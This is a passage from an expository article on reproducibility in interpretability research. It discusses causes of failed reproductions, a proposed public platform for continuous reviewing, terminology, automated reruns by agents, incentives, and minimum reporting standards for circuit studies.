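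| The discovery objective that didn't run in Mahale's study | Record-keeping | – |

Interpretation is the main cause in four cases, statistics in one and record-keeping in one. These counts don't measure how common each problem is, because researchers tend to publish disagreements that teach them something about the model. A team that can't get old code to run, or can't find the original prompts, may give up. Record-keeping failures are therefore probably much more common than one in six.

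### Continuous public reviewing

Lan and colleagues propose "continuous reviewing", in which researchers would post reproductions, negative results and corrections on a public platform at any time, including results too small for a paper. The platform would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If one of those assumptions turned out to be false, everyone following the claim would get a warning. Over time, the community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines that anyone could challenge.

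Much of this discussion takes place in comments and social media posts, where other researchers may never find it. Lan and colleagues cite a dispute about sparse autoencoders trained on randomly initialised models, in which one person replied that an experiment under discussion had already been done at least three times.

The platform would need consistent terms. Lan and colleagues use "replication" for repeating exactly the same study and "reproduction" for a study under varied conditions, which is nearly the reverse of ACM's current definitions. Without agreed definitions, a search for replications would return both kinds of study.

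Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could rerun the code behind published results and trace long chains of claims, while people check the output for invented facts. Lindsey and colleagues list automated hypothesis testing as an open question. An agent with a complete manifest could repeat a discovery on new prompts or with a hundred seeds, which would catch many statistical failures. But rerunning the code wouldn't have settled the dispute over $S_5$, because someone still had to notice the five vectors.

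**Effort and incentives.** Checking an interpretation takes skilled work. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they explained by hand, so all 20 tasks would take about 20 days at that rate. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that such work brings little prestige compared with a new paper. They want their proposed platform to give reviewers a public portfolio and to credit people for partial contributions, which might help, but only if employers value the portfolio. The platform also needs active users, and Lan and colleagues say they have yet to recruit them. People had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of Lindsey and colleagues' review, but making a graph takes much less effort than checking someone else's.

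Critics could say the field is too young for fixed rules or that its methods change too quickly. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines would be minimal and open to revision, and that general techniques such as activation patching are likely to last.

One of their own examples, an imagined audit of a medical model, suggests that the worry is justified. The auditors reject a paper because it measured only the probability of the label "urgent", and they ask for a new study based on logit differences or KL divergence. But a rule that accepted logit difference alone would miss changes in the probabilities of other words, because that metric compares only the two answers.

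The objection is weaker against reporting rules. Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology, the 2001 standard for microarray experiments, which specifies the minimum information a study must report. Researchers could adopt a similar rule for circuits now, requiring a manifest, while they continue to argue about which metric is best and what counts as a good explanation.
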